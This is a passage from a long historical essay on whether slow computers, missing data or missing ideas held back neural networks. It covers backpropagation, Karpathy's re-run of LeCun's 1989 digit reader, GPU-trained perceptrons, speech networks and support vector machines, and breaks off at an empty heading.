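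The same doubt applies to the researchers who, as Hanson pointed out, chose fields they thought were limited by knowledge. They attributed slow progress to the enormous amount of knowledge they estimated programs still needed. People who worked on these problems every day probably had some idea of what was stopping them, so their judgment does support the knowledge view across a large part of AI. But if their machines stayed near 1 MIPS, as Moravec says, they had little chance to learn what a machine a thousand times faster would have changed.

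### What a single layer cannot do

The history of multilayer neural networks is the best historical evidence that AI was missing an idea. The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s, usually had only one layer of learnable weights. In its simplest form, it takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂, and outputs 1 if the sum is greater than a threshold t and 0 otherwise.

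Such a perceptron cannot compute "exclusive or", for which the output should be 1 when exactly one input is 1. The four possible pairs of inputs require that

0 ≤ t, w₁ > t, w₂ > t and w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is at least zero, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ must be greater than t. This contradicts the fourth condition. A faster computer would not help, because no weights and threshold meet all four conditions.

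Adding a hidden layer between the inputs and the output solves the problem. One hidden unit switches on when at least one input is 1, and another when both are. The output unit switches on when the first hidden unit is on and the second is off. A person can choose the weights for this network by hand in a few minutes, but nobody had a reliable way for a network to learn them from examples.

Rosenblatt and the engineer Bernard Widrow both used units that jump from off to on at a threshold. A small change to a weight usually leaves such a unit's output unchanged, so it does not show which way to adjust the weight. The trainer at least knows the right answer for an output unit, but does not know what a hidden unit's output should have been.

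Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert set out the limits of single-layer networks in their book *Perceptrons* (1969) and judged, without proof, that training networks with more layers was hopeless. Neural network research was already in trouble by the mid-1960s, and Olazaran says the book completed its decline. He also thinks the book helped later researchers by making clear which problem they had to solve.

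### How backpropagation trains the hidden layer

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a method that worked. They replaced the jump in each unit's output with a smooth S-shaped curve, so that a small change in a weight always changes the output a little.

Suppose the right answer is 1 and the output unit gives 0.7. The program multiplies the shortfall by the slope to get an error signal:

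0.3 × (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.063.

A hidden unit with an output of 0.6 is connected to this output unit by a weight of 2. The program sends the signal back through that weight and multiplies it by the hidden unit's own slope:

0.063 × 2 × (0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.030.

The result is positive, so a higher output from the hidden unit would have reduced the error. The program slightly raises the weights from the inputs that were on. If there are several output units, the program adds up the signals from all of them. With the old units, the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the signal would be zero.

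Smooth units also permit a cruder method, nudging one weight at a time to see whether the error falls. For a network with N weights, this takes N + 1 runs, each using about two operations per weight. Backpropagation needs about six operations per weight in total, so the cruder method takes roughly N/3 times as many operations. The saving from backpropagation therefore grows with the size of the network. With 10,000 weights it is more than 3,000-fold, and computers that double in speed every two years would take about 23 years to provide as much.

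### Why it took until the 1980s

Parts of the method predate the 1970 publication that Schmidhuber credits. Yann LeCun, who developed a similar technique in 1985, noted that control engineers had described procedures so close to it that one could credit the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin with discovering it in the late 1950s. Olazaran objects that such precursors explain little unless somebody used them to build a learning algorithm for neural networks.

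Paul Werbos, then a doctoral student at Harvard, tried to do this. He told Olazaran that he took the idea to Minsky in 1970 or 1971, and that Minsky said it was not promising and that everyone in the business modelled neurons as on-off switches. In 1972 Werbos wrote a 20-page paper on training multilayer perceptrons, and a Harvard scientist told him that it would work but was not enough for a doctorate. His 1974 thesis applied the method to political forecasting instead. He proposed a neural network project again in 1981, without success. By Werbos's account, nobody rejected the idea because of the cost of computing.

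Minsky gave Olazaran other reasons. He said that backpropagation typically needs 100,000 repetitions and cannot learn anything difficult, and that computers in 1970 were "perhaps too slow and expensive" for it. He also expected it to get stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves even though better settings exist. Papert, however, wrote in 1988 that researchers could have run the influential new demonstrations "in 1970 with ease". Olazaran reads this as a debating tactic to make backpropagation look obvious, although researchers in the 1960s had searched for such a method and failed to find one.

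Minsky and Papert seem to have been each right, but about networks of different sizes. A network for "exclusive or" with two hidden units has nine adjustable numbers, including thresholds, and four examples to learn. At six operations per number per example, 100,000 passes through the examples take about 22 million operations. A 1-MIPS computer would need 22 seconds, or a few minutes if each operation takes several instructions. With 10,000 weights and 1,000 examples, the same number of passes would take at least ten weeks.

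A researcher in 1970 could therefore have shown in an afternoon that hidden layers can learn. The field waited another fifteen years for that demonstration because it lacked the idea, or people willing to take it seriously. Slow machines do not explain the delay, since by Moravec's own figures the typical AI computer had become cheaper by then but hardly faster.

But small demonstrations would not have settled Minsky's worry about local minima. Finding out whether large networks got stuck required training them many times, and few people would have tried that at ten weeks a run. In 1988 Papert was still complaining that the published examples were toy-sized and that no theory showed the method would keep working on realistic problems.

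## The view that several things had to arrive together

Papert's complaint about toy-sized examples stayed largely true for another twenty years. Some networks read handwriting well, but few people got networks with several hidden layers to do anything else impressive. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three researchers who popularised backpropagation in 1986, gives three reasons in *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a lecture from a 2012 online course. He says that computers were thousands of times too slow, that labelled datasets were hundreds of times too small, and that researchers started deep networks from badly chosen weights. A later and better-known version of the list changes the first two figures to millions and thousands, and adds a fourth problem, the wrong non-linearity, meaning the curve that turns a unit's summed input into its output. The figures are rough impressions, not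 based on measurements.

On this view compute was one complement among several, because each shortage limited how much good it would have done to relieve the others.

### How each shortage limits the rest

Suppose a laboratory in 1990 had owned a million labelled pictures and wanted to train a multilayer perceptron with a million weights. A single pass through the pictures takes 6 × 10¹² operations, or about ten weeks on a 1-MIPS computer, and training needs many passes, so most of the pictures would have gone unused. A laboratory with a very fast computer and only a thousand pictures would have had too little data. A network with far more weights than examples can memorise the examples, and further training then does little for its performance on new pictures.

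Bad starting weights waste both data and compute. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, worked out why. Researchers commonly drew each starting weight at random from between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of units in the previous layer. Numbers spread evenly over that range have a variance (here, their average squared size) of 1/(3n). If every layer has n units and the slope of the curve is about 1, each unit's error signal is a sum of n signals from the layer above, each multiplied by one of these weights. Its variance is therefore

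n × 1/(3n) = 1/3

of the variance one layer up. After five layers it has fallen to 1/243, which makes a typical signal about a sixteenth of its original size. The numbers travelling forwards through the network shrink in the same way. Since the change to a weight depends on both, every layer starts out learning at a similar rate, but the rate drops with each layer added. For layers of equal size, the remedy is to widen the range by a factor of √3, so that the 1/3 becomes 1.

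The choice of curve matters too. The S-shaped curve from 1986 has a slope of at most 0.25, which drops to nearly zero when a unit's output is close to 0 or 1. Glorot and Bengio trained networks to recognise triangles, parallelograms and ellipses in pictures that a program generated as needed, so the data could not run out. In networks with the S-shaped curve, the outputs of the top hidden layer soon fell to almost zero, which blocked the error signal to the layers below. A network with four hidden layers eventually recovered but ended up worse than networks with other curves, and one with five never recovered during training.

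That network had about five million weights. Glorot and Bengio compared settings after five million updates on ten pictures each, and a run of that length takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, roughly seven times the end point of the pre-2010 trend. Data was unlimited and compute was plentiful for the time, but the activation curve and the starting weights were the binding constraint. Researchers later preferred the rectified linear unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones, where its slope is always 1.

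The items on Hinton's list can also partly replace one another. In pre-training, a program first trains one layer to reconstruct the pixels of unlabelled pictures, then a second layer to reconstruct the outputs of the first, and so on. Hinton explains in *How to do backpropagation in a brain* that backpropagation then begins with sensible features, which the labels only have to adjust slightly. The method helps most when labelled examples are few, according to the abstract of his 2015 talk *Deep Learning*. A laboratory short of labels could therefore have used extra compute to pre-train on unlabelled pictures.

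### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argues that the kind of computer matters as well as the amount of computing. She says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than its rivals. She borrows the first sentence of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, about happy and unhappy families, to argue that a project needs many things to go right and can fail if one is missing.

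Her main example is the neural network. Training one consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which involves many simple multiplications that can be done at the same time. The standard processor, or CPU, is built to carry out complicated instructions in sequence, and it fetches data from memory through a single channel, which soon limits the speed of training. GPUs can do many of the multiplications at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

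Counting processors exaggerates the difference, because each GPU contains hundreds of small execution units. But the comparison shows that a computer's nominal power can be a poor predictor of how well it runs a particular method, as Moravec found with the Connection Machine. Someone who thinks compute was the main constraint can accept this and measure speed on the task itself. By that measure, researchers with unsuitable chips were short of compute, and this half of the hardware lottery argument becomes a more careful version of Moravec's view.

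Hooker also says that training networks with many layers on CPUs wasn't possible. That goes too far, since Google's 16,000 cores were CPU cores. Unsuitable chips made training slower and more expensive, perhaps by enough that hardly anybody tried. She faults the parallel machines of the 1980s, including the Connection Machine, for favouring logic programming over neural networks. But one of the Connection Machine's builders said in an interview with Web of Stories that people did use it for neural networks, and that it was still thousands of times too slow.

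The software half of Hooker's argument is harder to explain as a shortage of compute. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers worked in LISP or Prolog, which suited logical expressions and therefore expert systems. People who wanted to build neural networks had no convenient language before Matlab in 1992, and most used lower-level ones such as C++. Toolkits like Torch followed about ten years later. Faster computers would not have provided this software, although a determined programmer could write a small network without it.

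It is not clear that this was luck, because McCarthy created LISP for the kind of AI he wanted to do, and the language was popular partly because the approach already was. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues similarly that researchers direct the design of chips as well as adapting to it, and that the dominant research programme shapes the tools people develop. Neural network researchers lacked good tools partly because their field was small, and it was small partly because neural networks had not yet achieved much.

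Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The closest thing to a direct observation is that capsule networks, an alternative to convolutional networks, run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and other chips designed around matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips tuned for transformers could similarly hold back other ways of generating text. Both cases show that hardware can make an idea hard to try, but not that the neglected idea was better.

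### Slow work on shared tools

Andrej Karpathy, a deep learning researcher who re-ran a 1989 network on a modern computer, credits even less glamorous work on infrastructure. He thinks Yann LeCun, who built the 1989 network, would easily have recognised AlexNet's design and training method, but the infrastructure around them had changed. Engineers had made chips faster and disks bigger. Others had built the image search and crowdsourcing services used to create ImageNet, the labelled photographs AlexNet learned from, and had written CUDA, which lets programmers use GPUs for work other than graphics. Karpathy calls these thousands of small improvements the "dark matter" of progress. He can't name any single thing that could have brought AlexNet forward by ten years, apart from supporting the large organisations that build such infrastructure.

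In the toy model, this is the case where compute, data and method all stand at 0.1. Multiplying any one or two of them by ten leaves performance at 0.1, while multiplying all three by ten raises it to 1. No single factor would then be the binding constraint, and money spent on improving only one would have been wasted.

Karpathy generalises from one success that he already knew about, and he doesn't measure how much each improvement contributed. Much of his dark matter is itself computing hardware. His account is compatible with faster chips having produced most of the progress, provided somebody also built the rest.

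### A loop of results, people and money

The essayist dynomight asks why nobody trained GPT-2, one of the first impressive language models, on the fastest supercomputer of 2005, which could have done it in about six weeks. Two answers are that the necessary methods did not exist and that the laboratory that owned the machine cared about nuclear weapons. Dynomight accepts both but wants to know why nobody had developed the methods or built such a machine for language.

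The explanation is a feedback loop. As computing got cheaper, people could run more experiments with demanding models. Some of the results were promising and attracted more researchers, whose ideas led to better results. Those results brought in still more researchers and more money for computing. Cheaper computing therefore sped up the rest of the loop as well as lowering the price of each experiment.

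Dynomight contrasts this with the moon landing. In 1961 the American government knew the physics of reaching the moon and wanted to get there, so it could justify a huge investment in advance. In 2000 nobody knew how to make language models much better, what that would cost, how long it would take or how good the models might become. Dynomight imagines people a thousand years after a catastrophe who have rebuilt the technology of 2005 and remember one fact about language models, that 10²¹ FLOP is enough to train a useful one. Dynomight thinks, but isn't certain, that they would build one sooner than we did. If so, one of the things missing was the knowledge that the effort would succeed.

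Hinton's lecture gives a small example of how much early results matter. He, Rumelhart and Williams worked out backpropagation in 1981 but dropped it after getting poor results on a problem. In 1985 Hinton tried the same problem again, and the method worked pretty well. He does not say what had changed, but one discouraging trial had delayed them by four years.

The loop complicates the definition of a binding constraint, which assumes that everything else stays fixed. More compute in 1990 might have achieved little if data, methods and people had stayed the same, but over ten years in which they could all respond, it might have achieved more than any other change. Dynomight doesn't estimate how strongly each step drives the next. A striking demonstration could also have started the loop, even if prices hadn't fallen.

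### Making the view predict something

Every invention has many necessary conditions, so listing them afterwards explains little. The view explains more only if it rules some things out.

If several things had to arrive together, relieving one shortage should have helped only briefly. If compute alone had been holding networks back, performance should have kept rising as machines got faster, whatever the data. The best evidence so far that gains stop concerns data rather than compute. Glorot and Bengio's five-layer network gained nothing from unlimited pictures. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, the winners of the first two ImageNet contests, in 2010 and 2011, barely improved on earlier work despite having far more labelled pictures. Those winners used support vector machines, so the result shows that more data was not enough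 for that method.

The view also implies that success should come soon after the last ingredient arrives. Speech recognition fits this well, since pre-training had been available since 2006 and GPUs came soon after. In *Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning*, Hinton recalls that his laboratory got a batch of GPUs in 2009 and that two students used them to train a network on a fairly small database of recordings. It did slightly better than systems that the field had taken thirty years to develop. For images, CUDA was available from 2006 and ImageNet from 2009. AlexNet followed in 2012, three years after ImageNet, which is a short delay compared with the 23 years since LeCun had trained a convolutional network with backpropagation. The last ingredient seems to have been GPUs for speech and labelled photographs for images.

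But anyone who chooses the list of ingredients after a success can nearly always find one that arrived shortly before it. A safer test is to vary two ingredients separately and then together. If they are complements, supplying both should help by more than the sum of the separate gains, as it did for the laboratory in the toy model. A large, steady gain from compute alone, with the old data and the old method, would count against the view.

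### Did cheap computing bring the rest?

People who put compute first can agree that data, software and better methods were all necessary, but argue that cheap computing produced them. Photographs piled up on the web because millions of people owned computers and digital cameras. Programmers wrote tools for GPUs because GPUs were cheap and fast. Researchers found better activation functions and starting weights once cheap computing let them experiment. Hinton leans this way in the Turing lecture. He mentions several technical advances and credits the people who collected the big databases, but calls the increase in computing power "the deciding factor".

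The reply is partly right about methods. A training run like Glorot and Bengio's would have taken nearly fifty years on a 1-MIPS computer and might have taken two or three weeks on one of the supercomputers of the time, so few people in 1990 could have watched a network of that size fail and asked why. Faster experiments gave people a reason to look for the remedy, but the calculation that leads to the factor of √3 needs only algebra, and Hochreiter had already analysed shrinking error signals in 1991.

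Whether cheaper computing explains the arrival of data and chips depends on who had access to it. If a funder had given every AI laboratory in 1990 a machine a thousand times faster, there would still have been no photographs on the web to label. Those came from the computers and cameras that the public bought. Video game sales funded the development of GPUs, and Hooker calls their later use for neural networks a fluke. Falling computing prices across the whole economy may well have been the underlying cause of most of the ingredients, but if only AI researchers had gained extra compute, they would have run short of data almost at once.

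## Old neural networks re-run with more computation

Several researchers have given old kinds of neural network far more computing power than their inventors had. This is the most direct way to check whether known methods needed only faster machines. In 2022 Karpathy re-ran a network that Yann LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Laboratories had trained in 1989 to read handwritten zip codes. As far as he knows, the 1989 network was the first trained end to end with backpropagation to be put to practical use.

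### A 1989 digit reader on a 2022 laptop

LeCun's network was convolutional. It had 9,760 weights and did about 64,000 multiplications to read one digit, a grey picture of 16 by 16 pixels. The group trained it on 7,291 digits, going through them 23 times, and tested it on another 2,007. Counting six operations per multiplication, to cover the additions and the backward pass, training took

6 × 64,000 × 7,291 × 23 ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP.

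This took three days on a SUN-4/260 workstation. Karpathy's laptop did it in about 90 seconds, nearly 3,000 times faster.

The original network misread 5.00% of the test digits and the re-run misread 4.09%, but this gap means little because the two networks used different digits. Karpathy believed that the original images were lost, so he made substitutes by shrinking pictures from MNIST, a later collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. He also had to guess how some of the layers were connected. But a set of zip-code digits with exactly the same numbers of training and test images survives at Stanford. The AT&T group supplied it, and its description calls the test digits notoriously difficult.

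Karpathy then added later methods one after another. He replaced the squared error with cross-entropy, an error measure suited to choosing among categories, and used AdamW, which sets a separate step size for each weight. He shifted the training images by up to one pixel to vary the training data. Finally, he added dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them, and switched the activation function to the rectified linear unit. In a separate experiment, he kept the 1989 method and used 50,000 images.

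| Version | Images | Passes | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1989 | 7,291 | 23 | 0.14% | 5.00% |
| Re-run, 2022 | 7,291 | 23 | 0.62% | 4.09% |
| With cross-entropy | 7,291 | 23 | 0.00% | 4.38% |
| And AdamW | 7,291 | 23 | 0.00% | 3.59% |
| And shifted images | 7,291 | 60 | 1.70% | 2.19% |
| And dropout, rectified linear units | 7,291 | 80 | 1.47% | 1.59% |
| 1989 method, more images | 50,000 | 100 | 2.03% | 2.74% |
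| All later methods, more images | 50,000 | – | 1.07% | 1.25% |

With about 2,000 test digits, chance can move the re-run's 82 errors by about nine in either direction, so the small changes near the top of the table could be due to chance. The fall from 82 errors to 32 is far too large for that.

Shifted images and dropout need longer training, and the last run on the original number of images took nearly four times as long as the first. The extra passes don't explain the improvement, because Karpathy found that more passes with the 1989 method barely helped. Another month of training with that method would have left LeCun's group with much the same digit reader. With the later methods, they could have cut its errors by about 60% in less than twelve days on the same workstation.

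Karpathy attributes the drop to 2.74% with more images to "the added data alone", but a hundred passes over 50,000 images is about 30 times as much computation as the original run, and would have taken the SUN workstation three months. Most of the gain probably did come from the new images, since extra passes had done so little on the small set, but a group in 1989 would have needed both the images and a way to process them.

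Some later inventions did not help in a network this small. Karpathy built a tiny transformer for images, with about as many weights and operations as LeCun's network, and could not get it to match the convolutional design. He notes that other advances, such as residual connections (shortcuts that carry a signal past a layer), matter only in much larger networks. These inventions seem to help only at larger scale, so a researcher who tried them in 1989 would have had no reason to keep them.

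### Training longer and training larger

More training passes probably did so little because the 1989 network was making only ten mistakes on its 7,291 training images by the end of its training, which left backpropagation almost nothing to correct. It still misread one test digit in twenty, because the training set contained too few examples of how people write. A network that does well on its training data and badly on new data usually needs more data, or a method that gets more out of the data it has.

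With 50,000 images and all the later methods, the two error rates are close, at 1.07% and 1.25%. Most of the remaining mistakes are of a kind that the network makes even on images it has trained on, so more images of the same sort could remove few of them, though a network with more weights might remove more. Karpathy likewise concludes that he had run out of easy improvements, and that further large gains would probably have required a bigger network, more work on training it and therefore a bigger computer. Compute would have become the binding constraint on the 1989 network only after somebody had supplied the images and the methods.

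LeCun's group built larger convolutional networks during the 1990s. In 1989, it had not considered one as large as its later LeNet-5, because training would have taken several weeks and required more images than the group had.

Longer training can sometimes help. In the 1990s LeCun's group also trained a multilayer perceptron with 1,000 hidden units on MNIST, making 10 to 20 passes through the training data, and its error rate on the test digits was 4.5%. In 2003 Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, got 1.6% from a similar network with 800 hidden units on the same images. They suggest that such improvements came from hardware about 30 times faster, which let them make hundreds of passes, and from using cross-entropy instead of squared error. They did not test the two changes separately on the plain images.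 On artificially distorted images, changing only the error measure reduced the error rate from 0.9% to 0.7%, a much smaller proportional improvement, so longer training may well account for a good part of the rest of the drop from 4.5% to 1.6%.

Ten or twenty passes may have been too few for the perceptron to learn all it could from 60,000 images. The benefit of another week of computing therefore depends on how much the network has already learned from its data, which a researcher can check by looking at its training error.

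### Big plain networks on a graphics card

In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, asked whether deep multilayer perceptrons did not work or only needed more training time. More complicated methods, such as support vector machines, had been beating plain perceptrons on MNIST for years, and researchers had come to rely on pre-training for deep networks. Cireşan and colleagues trained five perceptrons with ordinary backpropagation on a GTX 280 graphics card, without pre-training or convolution.

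The card ran backpropagation about 40 times faster than a standard processor of the time. The paper also says that processors had been at least 20 times slower when researchers first tried perceptrons on MNIST, more than a decade earlier. One can estimate from these two figures how long each run would have taken without the card.

| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Test error | Time on the GTX 280 | On a 2010 processor | On one 20 times slower |
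|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 0.49% | 23.4 hours | 39 days | 2.1 years |
| 3 | 3.26 | 0.46% | 44.2 hours | 74 days | 4.0 years |
| 4 | 6.69 | 0.41% | 66.7 hours | 111 days | 6.1 years |
| 5 | 12.11 | 0.35% | 114.5 hours | 191 days | 10.5 years |
| 9 | 8.86 | 0.44% | 107.7 hours | 180 days | 9.8 years |

The best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits. The previous records were 39 and 40 errors. A difference of four or five digits could be luck, but the network had at least matched the most elaborate methods available. Training took more than 10¹⁵ weight updates, or about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP at six operations each. That is nearly 100,000 times the compute of the 1989 digit reader and about 30 times the compute at the end of the pre-2010 trend.

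A type of network that researchers had dismissed as too simple matched the record once it was large enough, and nobody could have trained the largest one on an ordinary computer in the 1990s. This is the best evidence for the claim that known methods needed only more compute. The same group's convolutional networks, also trained on graphics cards, went on to win image-recognition contests in 2011.

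A patient researcher could have seen part of this result much earlier. Cireşan and colleagues report that networks with up to 12 million weights got below 1% error in under two hours on the graphics card. The same training would have taken about two months on a processor 800 times slower. At that speed, the researcher could have made only six attempts a year, and so would have needed suitable settings from the start.

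Two of those settings were better than a researcher in 1986 would probably have chosen. The activation function ran from −1.7 to 1.7 instead of from 0 to 1, and the starting weights ranged from −0.05 to 0.05. For a layer of 1,000 units, the common rule of 1/√n gives a narrower range of ±0.032. The "plain" networks of 2010 therefore started close to the ±0.055 that Glorot and Bengio recommended that year. Both changes are easy to make without a faster machine.

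Cireşan and colleagues conclude that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software." The older record of 0.40% makes that doubtful even for digits. Simard and colleagues set it in 2003 with a convolutional network, trained without a graphics card. Based on their description of its layers, the network did about 300,000 multiplications per image. The perceptron that came closest to that error rate, at 0.41%, needed 6.7 million, or about 22 times as many. On this task, convolution reduced computation by a factor at least half as large as the 40-fold speed-up from the graphics card, and researchers had known about convolution since before 1989.

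### The deformed images

The large perceptrons also trained on far more images than MNIST contains. Before every pass, the program deformed all 60,000 training images in new ways, so the networks rarely trained on the same image twice. The largest network received more than 10¹⁵ weight updates, which implies that it trained on over 80 million images.

Some of the deformations were stretches and rotations, but the most useful was the elastic distortion that Simard and colleagues had introduced in 2003. Their program assigns every pixel a random horizontal and vertical shift, smooths the shifts so that neighbouring pixels move together, multiplies them by a constant and redraws the digit. With moderate smoothing, the result looks like the same digit written by a less steady hand. Too little scrambles the picture, and too much just moves the whole digit.

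Simard and colleagues trained a network with 800 hidden units and got an error rate of 1.6% with the original images, 1.1% with stretches and rotations, and 0.70% with elastic distortions. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues trained several networks of the same size and found a similar gap in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011).

| | Original images | Deformed images |
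|---|---|---|
| 800 hidden units, about 0.7 million weights | about 1.8% | about 0.7% |
| Five hidden layers, 12.11 million weights | not reported | 0.35% |

Deforming the images removed about 60% of the small network's errors. Making the network 18 times larger then removed half of those that remained. There is no result for a large network trained on the original images, which would settle how much compute could do alone. Cireşan and colleagues say that deformation was essential to stop the large networks from memorising their training images, so they evidently expected a poor score without it. If the large network also misread about 1.8% of the images, as the small one did, compute and deformation would clearly be complements, because the extra compute would reduce errors only when the images were deformed.

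The deformed images partly support the view that computing power mattered most, since a program made them in a minute and a half per pass on one processor and nobody had to collect or label more digits. But the program also relied on people's knowledge that a slightly bent 7 is still a 7, and Simard and colleagues describe the distortions as adding prior knowledge about the task. The method also works unusually well for handwriting. Bending a photograph of a dog's face can't produce a view of the dog from behind, so a group that wanted to recognise objects in 2003 could not have made up for a shortage of photographs in the same way.

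The two sets of experiments with digits are consistent because they used the extra compute differently. In Karpathy's check, it went into more passes over 7,291 images that the network had already learned, which achieved almost nothing. On the graphics card, it went into a much larger network and enough varied images to train it, and the error rate halved.

### Larger networks for speech

Speech researchers scaled up the multilayer perceptron while the design was still fairly new. In *Connectionist Speech Recognition of Broadcast News*, Robinson, Cook and colleagues (2000) worried that their simple networks could not make use of large amounts of data. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 units, testing each size on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of 74 hours of recorded news. These sixteen combinations make a complete table of the kind missing for digits.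 Errors fell significantly across the whole range when the researchers increased the size of the network in step with the data.

In experiments on the same task, *Size matters* (Ellis and Morgan, 1999) found that, for a limited training time, about 25 training examples per weight gave the best results, where an example is one short slice of sound. Training time is roughly proportional to weights times examples, so under this rule a machine ten times faster should be used to train a network about 3.2 times larger on 3.2 times as much data (3.2 × 3.2 ≈ 10). A laboratory that can't get the extra recordings loses part of the benefit of the faster machine. The 1989 digit reader had fewer than one image per weight, although the right ratio surely differs between tasks.

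Robinson and colleagues then doubled the largest network to 8,000 hidden units and nearly doubled the recordings, to 142 hours. Training took 21 days on special-purpose hardware and about 10¹⁵ weight updates, the same order of magnitude as the record digit network of 2010. So at least one group could train on that scale in the late 1990s. In combination with a second kind of network, the larger network lowered the word error rate from 27.2% to 25.4%, or about 7% fewer errors with roughly four times the compute. Some of that gain came from better labels. Ellis and Morgan also saw diminishing returns in their largest systems.

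A decade later, deep networks improved speech recognition far more. *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014) describes them as quite similar to the older speech networks, but with more computing power, more recordings and better training procedures. Researchers at first credited pre-training, but networks that started from random weights also reached the best scores on several speech tests, so a lack of pre-training was not what had held speech recognition back. This strengthens the case that it had lacked both compute and data, though the later networks were also deeper than those in the 1990s experiments, which had only one hidden layer.

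### A language model from 2003

The digit and speech networks were designed well enough for their tasks that larger versions could keep improving. In *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models*, Sun and Iyyer (2021) scaled up a 2003 network that predicts the next word of a text, and found that its design set a limit. The network turns each of the preceding words into a list of numbers, joins the lists end to end and passes them through ordinary layers. It uses only a fixed number of words at a time.

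On modern hardware, the old network did much better than Sun and Iyyer had expected. When both models were given only a short stretch of text, it even predicted words better than a standard transformer. But it did poorly when the right word depended on something much earlier in the text, a case transformers handle well. Sun and Iyyer also replaced the transformer's first self-attention layer, which relates words to one another, with the old network's way of joining nearby words, and got small but consistent improvements on three sets of text. Researchers in 2003 had therefore underestimated what their network could do with more compute, but they would still have needed another design to handle long passages.

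## Why support vector machines displaced neural networks in the 1990s

Researchers abandoned neural networks in the 1990s even though computers were rapidly getting faster, which is odd if old networks could improve so much with more training. Hinton recalls in *The ups and downs of back propagation* that by the late 1990s most serious machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation and thought support vector machines had replaced it. Psychologists still used backpropagation to model the mind, and companies used it to detect credit card fraud. According to Simard and colleagues, the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, pointed out in 2000 that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while papers on support vector machines were more likely to be.

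Support vector machines came from the laboratory that had built the best digit-reading networks. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, writes that they were invented in 1991 in Larry Jackel's group at Bell Laboratories, where LeCun and the mathematician Vladimir Vapnik both worked. Guyon had already compared neural networks with older kernel methods in Paris in 1989. A colleague, Bernhard Boser, took the decisive step by programming one of Vapnik's algorithms.

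### The widest margin

Suppose each example is a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of every pixel in a picture, and has a label y of +1 or −1 that gives its class. A straight boundary between the two classes consists of the points where w·x + b = 0. Here w is a list of weights, w·x is the sum of each weight times the matching number in x, and b is a constant. Many boundaries may separate the classes. A support vector machine picks the one with the widest empty strip around it, so a new example that differs slightly from an old one will probably still fall on the correct side.

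If one scales w and b so that w·x + b equals +1 or −1 at the nearest examples, the strip is 2/‖w‖ wide, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A wide strip therefore requires a small ‖w‖. Real classes often overlap, and Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, extended the method to data that no boundary separates perfectly. Their version chooses w, b and the numbers zᵢ to

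minimise ½‖w‖² + C(z₁ + … + zₙ)

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − zᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every example i.

There are n examples. Example i has numbers xᵢ and label yᵢ, and zᵢ is how far it falls short of its own edge of the strip. The user chooses C, which sets how much weight these shortfalls get relative to the width of the strip.

The problem is convex, so training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Two people who use the same examples and the same C will get the same boundary.

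### Comparing examples with a kernel

A straight boundary can't compute "exclusive or", which is why a single-layer perceptron can't either. One remedy is to add products of the inputs as extra inputs and look for a straight boundary in this larger space. But a picture of 28 by 28 pixels has about 16 billion products of up to four pixels.

A kernel makes it unnecessary to compute them. It is a function K(u, v) that takes two examples and gives the value that u·v would have in the larger space. With K(u, v) = (u·v + 1)⁴, a program takes all 16 billion products into account using fewer than 800 multiplications. To classify a new example x, it computes

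f(x) = b + a₁y₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙyₙK(x, xₙ)

and answers +1 if the result is positive and −1 if it is negative. The numbers aᵢ are weights that training attaches to the examples. Many of them are usually zero. The examples with positive weights are the support vectors, which lie at the edge of the strip, inside it or on the wrong side. Training finds the weights by solving the same convex problem in another form:

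maximise Σᵢ aᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼyᵢyⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ)

subject to 0 ≤ aᵢ ≤ C and Σᵢ aᵢyᵢ = 0.

For "exclusive or", write the inputs as +1 and −1 and use K(u, v) = (u·v + 1)². Comparing an example with itself gives 9, and comparing it with any of the other three gives 1. Training sets every aᵢ to 1/8 and b to 0. For an example whose label is +1,

f = (9 + 1 − 1 − 1) ÷ 8 = 1,

and for one whose label is −1, f is −1. The machine gets all four cases right without having to train a hidden layer.

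Another popular choice is the Gaussian kernel, K(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖²/σ²). It equals 1 for identical examples and falls towards zero as they become less alike. The user chooses σ, which sets how fast the kernel falls.

### What people disliked about networks

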